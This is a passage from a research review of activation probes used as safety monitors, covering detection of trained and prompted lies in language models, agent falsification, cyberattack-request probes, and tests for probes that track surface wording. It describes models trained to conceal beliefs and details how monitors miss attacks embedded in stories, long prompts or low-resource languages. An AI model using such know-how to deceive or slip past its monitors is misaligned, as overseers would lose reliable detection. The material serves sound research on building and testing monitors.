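Most of these probes were trained on models told to lie, but a safety monitor should also catch a model that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues compared detection in the two cases. They first tested detectors on prompted lies in 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and found that detection improved as models became more capable. They then trained 13 models to conceal something. One, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender.

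A model that has only learned to produce a false sentence may not believe otherwise, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed a belief that contradicted its answer. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
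|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the answer and the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. Both probes still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on trained lies, so part of their low accuracy comes from thresholds that no longer fit the data.

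Cooney and colleagues also told ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret, without training them to do so. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still did poorly, so it apparently doesn't work on this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its problems, rather than the kind of lie.

The wording of the follow-up question made little difference on average. On prompted lies, the median was 0.82 for "Did you lie?" and 0.79 for both the question about honesty and the one about truthfulness. Wording could matter more for individual models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 when asked about lying, 0.73 about honesty and 0.78 about truthfulness. Each wording had its own newly trained probe, so some of these differences may be chance. Training on a wider range of deceptive instructions didn't improve the universal probe, whose median fell from 0.84 to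 0.81.

### Where probes work well

The best evidence in favour of safety probes comes from cyberattack requests, where what the probe is meant to detect is in the text it reads and security experts can label examples. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on data that differed from the training data in several ways, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they asked to classify the same prompts.

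| Error | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attack requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

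The second row matters most for wording because it covers legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The improved probe flagged fewer than half as many of these questions as Gemini did, while catching the same share of short attacks. Its training data included similar harmless questions, so a probe can learn not to flag a question for its topic alone when it is trained on both harmless and harmful examples of that topic.

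The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens, a problem unrelated to concepts. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and each of those tokens scores 5 while every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.999, so the prompt looks harmless. The improved probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 5.

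Kramár and colleagues had a model hide each attack request in a story, and checked that the replies were still harmful. The improved probe missed five times as many of these requests as plain ones. Gemini also missed more of them, but the increase was much smaller. Only the wording around the attacks had changed, so at least part of the probe's success depends on how people usually phrase attacks.

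Even so, the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts the probe was uncertain about, the combination had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. A combination could also outperform Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on this work, but these error rates come from test sets, not live use.

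Probes can also do well at detecting some deceptive behaviour by AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. At a false positive rate of 2% it caught 56.8% of the cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what the agents had done. The probe therefore found signs of falsification in the records rather than in the agents' internal states. This is useful for an audit but doesn't support the idea that a probe can read a model's own intention to deceive.

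## How can a monitor be tested for failures that depend on wording?

A developer can detect that a probe follows a surface cue instead of the concept only by checking its results separately on cases where one is present without the other.

### Crossing a concept with a word

Suppose a developer has a probe for requests to break into computer systems and suspects that it responds to the word "hack". The developer collects four groups of texts, including harmless ones like "a hack for peeling garlic", and counts how many the probe flags. The figures are invented:

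| | Contains "hack" | Doesn't contain "hack" |
|---|---|---|
| Request to break in | 92% | 40% |
| Harmless request | 35% | 1% |

In an ordinary test set, the word and the concept might agree in 95% of cases, so that 95% of break-in requests contain "hack" and 95% of harmless requests don't. The probe then catches

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40% = 89.4%

of the break-in requests and gives false alarms on

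0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 35% = 2.7%

of the harmless ones. These figures look good, but the probe misses 60% of the break-in requests that lack the word. On a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, it would catch 66% with 18% false alarms.

The table also shows that the probe responds almost as strongly to the word "hack" as to the concept of a break-in. Adding the word raises the share of flagged texts by 52 percentage points for break-in requests and 34 for harmless ones, an average of 43. Changing a harmless request into a break-in request raises the share by an average of 48 points.

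To test whether a probe depends on a particular word, it is more efficient to deliberately collect enough texts with and without that word than to draw a larger random sample. Among 200 randomly sampled break-in requests, only about ten would lack the word, and the probe might catch anywhere from two to six of them by chance. However, deliberate collection can only test a cue that somebody already suspects.

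### Which failures to expect

The evidence on words, phrases and concepts suggests several other ways a probe could fail. A failure is labelled "Predicted" when the evidence for it comes from people or from models' internal states, not from tests of safety probes.

| Possible failure | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the wrong token | Score the same request alone and inside a longer text, at every token | Observed |
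| The tokenizer splits a familiar word in an unusual way | Compare texts that differ only in how their words are split | Predicted |
| An unrelated word shares a token with the training examples | Test harmless texts that contain the shared token | Predicted |
| The words of a phrase don't show its meaning | Compare literal and figurative uses of the same phrase | Predicted |
| One term covers several states | Report results for each kind of case separately | Observed for deception |
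| The same sentence can be a lie or an honest answer | Keep the sentence fixed and vary what the model knows | Observed |
| The concept has no short name | Leave one kind of case out of training and test on it | Predicted |
| A harmless text has the same topic as a harmful one | Use matched pairs | Observed |
| The language changes | Translate harmful requests and similar harmless ones | Observed |

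*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied probes that read only the last token of a prompt. These probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but missed many of the same requests when other text surrounded them. Doda then ran the probes on every token. In each missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request, the probe flagged it at the request's own tokens. However, flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high also flagged every harmless prompt in the test, so a test of which tokens to read needs to include harmless texts.

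A score can also depend on what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to read a model's final answer from its activations while it wrote out its reasoning. The readout recovered the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion first mentioned it, and 86% of the time one token before. Just before the model mentioned a wrong option, a readout could recover that option 97% of the time. A high score may therefore reflect the next word rather than a decision. Developers can check for this by testing the readout where the model is about to mention something other than its final answer.

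### Matched texts

A request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it after an attack use many of the same words. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart. For each of five models, Schwarz trained a probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic.

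| | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts written to sound dangerous. The probes flagged almost none of them, but a probe that does well on one set of difficult harmless texts may do poorly on another.

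Within the pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner 83% to 93% of the time. A monitor with a single threshold needs more than the right order within each pair. If the harmful requests in two pairs score 5 and 3 and their harmless partners score 4 and 2, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scores 4.

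Matching removes only some cues. Text-only classifiers trained on the broad data had AUROCs of just 0.54 and 0.57 on the pairs, but when Schwarz trained a word-based classifier on some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, it reached 0.955. Probes trained on the pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995. Because the word-based classifier did nearly as well, these scores are only weak evidence that the probes detect the intended distinction rather than the words that tend to express it.

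Developers should always report a text-only baseline like this. The benchmark researchers use for evaluation awareness looks much less demanding once we know that Noël separated its two classes just by counting words, with an AUROC of 0.993. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) rewrote moral questions to remove wording that gave away whether they were about rules or consequences. Its probe scored 0.594 on the rewritten questions, while a simple keyword list scored 0.750.

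Harmless controls can rule out one cue at a time. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect malicious instructions on an AI agent's screen. The probe separated screens with such instructions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC was only 0.537 when the added text was a harmless banner. So the probe wasn't responding merely to an extra box on the screen. But the banners didn't read like instructions, so it could still be responding to any instruction, harmful or not.

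Developers can instead try to remove a cue from the activations. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends subtracting the part of the activations that a text's format predicts, then retraining the probe on the rest. It warns that this can remove some of the real signal.

### New expressions

A probe for leaked secrets could be trained on "reveal" and "let slip", then tested on "spill the beans", which was not in its training data. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) uses this design for metaphors, keeping some verbs out of training to test whether a classifier has learned general signs of metaphor or facts about particular verbs. It also tests the context and the verb separately.

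The test should include literal uses of an idiom, such as a cook spilling beans, since a probe that flags every use of the phrase hasn't learned the idiom's meaning. A probe may also fail on a new phrase because the model doesn't represent its meaning, so the developer should first check that the model can explain the phrase. Passing the test shows only that the probe works on the expressions tested, and even those may share tokens or typical contexts with the training examples.

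For a concept with no short name, such as the varied parts of a cyberattack, developers can leave a whole kind of case out of the probe's training data instead of a word. If the probe then misses that kind, it probably isn't detecting a state that all the cases share.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) sets a word's usual meaning against a new definition, much like the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with little meaning of its own. The experiment measures the model's answers, but developers could use the same texts to test whether a probe for medicine responds to the word or to its new meaning. A probe that responds to "doctor" here isn't necessarily wrong, because the model might briefly activate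 the usual meaning, as Swinney's listeners did with the wrong meaning of "bugs".

Paraphrases raise a similar problem when a probe is supposed to predict the model's behaviour, because new wording can change the behaviour too. A developer therefore has to recheck the model's behaviour after each paraphrase before counting a changed score as an error. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) selected cases where a paraphrase changed what the model did, and every monitor did worse on these cases, even with the original wording.

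One or two paraphrases are too few to test a monitor. Noël measured evaluation awareness in four sizes of the same model, using 36 pairs of wordings. The correlation between the awareness score and the model's size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, so a researcher who used only one pair could have concluded either that larger models are more aware or that they are less aware. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine wordings, if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

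The probe must also stay the same throughout the test. When Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 versions of its instructions for the game with allies and rivals, most of the apparent effect of wording came from retraining the probe for each version. The retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the conversations with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

### Translation

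Translation changes nearly all the words at once and is meant to preserve the meaning. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes for harmful requests in English and tested them in nine other languages. One set of tests used ordinary harmless requests for comparison, and the other used harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. These are some of the AUROCs for a Qwen model:

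| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A developer who ran only the easier test would conclude that the probe works in Amharic, but on the harder test it is close to guessing. The two tests used different harmful requests, layers and training data, so the similar harmless requests may not explain all of the difference between the columns. But the decline from English to Amharic within the harder test doesn't depend on that comparison.

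Poor translation could cause the same decline. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, yet AUROC fell by 0.21 from the easier test to the harder one in Telugu, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it can't be ruled out, because translating back into English can hide an error. If "shoot a portrait" became a phrase about guns in Telugu, the same software might still turn it back into "shoot a portrait".

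Probes transfer better between widely used languages. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie detector trained in English had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were matched for length.

Translated texts may also keep English phrasing and miss local ways of expressing a threat or a lie. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) defends its translated prompts by reporting that they activated the same units in the model as the English ones, but leftover English phrasing could be the reason. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) has a better design, comparing literal translations with versions adapted to the local culture. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) reasonably calls translated benchmarks a necessary first step but not sufficient.

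### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising the right answer for each word. Li and Subramani checked for this by giving each word form a random label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this check, called a control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word in a sentence. In the control task, each word had one randomly chosen part of speech, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective every time it appeared. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

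| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network's result is much weaker evidence about the language model, because the network could have memorised most of the answers. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words were easier to recognise in the first.

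*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method because the control task gives "love" the same label every time, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective of those compared, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

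Researchers still use control tasks. Wang and colleagues, for example, subtracted control scores for 12 linguistic concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the model genuinely encodes the property, but that conclusion is too strong for a safety probe. Suppose the developer of the "hack" probe trained a control probe on the same texts with random labels. The control probe would score about 0.5 on new texts and the real probe would score far higher, so the real probe would have high selectivity even though it relies heavily on one word.

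A control needs to target the cue that the monitor is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

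Noël adapted the idea to directions for evaluation awareness. The published score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, above or below, at the layer where this distance is largest, so even a meaningless direction will score above zero. Each published direction is an average of differences between paired prompts. To find out how high a meaningless direction would score, Noël reversed the sign of a random selection of these differences before averaging. The resulting directions contained no information about evaluation but reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

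### Reading information is not the same as finding its use

A probe that passes all these tests may still detect something the model doesn't use. This possibility matters most when the probe is meant to detect the model's own deception.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value from the final layer 74% of the time when the model had given a wrong one. Chance was about 2%.

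In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied the difference between what probes can decode and what a model uses, in small models that complete sequences such as "([{}])". To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the last one still open. Probes could also read how many brackets were open, but removing the directions for this number from the activations barely affected accuracy. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 when they blocked a random position. They also found that the number of open brackets helps direct attention, so the model makes some use of it.

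Researchers often remove a probe's direction to test whether a model uses the information the probe reads, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often leaves the information in place. Suppose a model stores the same value y in two numbers, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model also uses the second number, its behaviour won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y.

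Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe works, the information is still there. A stronger test removes one direction after another until no new linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when the probe directions were removed, but less than 3% when random ones were. Removing single directions had made some of the same information look unimportant. The stronger test still can't remove information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

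An intervention can also show which features in a probe affect the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for a Gemma model into features. Only about 12% of the probe's most heavily weighted features were also among those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 23 of these shared features changed 10.5% of the answers, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1.0% for random ones. Most of these changes turned "True" into "False", so they didn't make the model more honest.

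If a probe fails to find information in a model's activations, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in image models that affected the count of objects even though probes could barely read the count from them. If adding a probe's direction to the activations doesn't change behaviour, that is also weak evidence against the probe, because the best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best one for producing it, as Bajwa and Poesio note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). An intervention also tests only the behaviour that researchers measure, so a state with no effect on a true-or-false answer might still affect what an agent does next.
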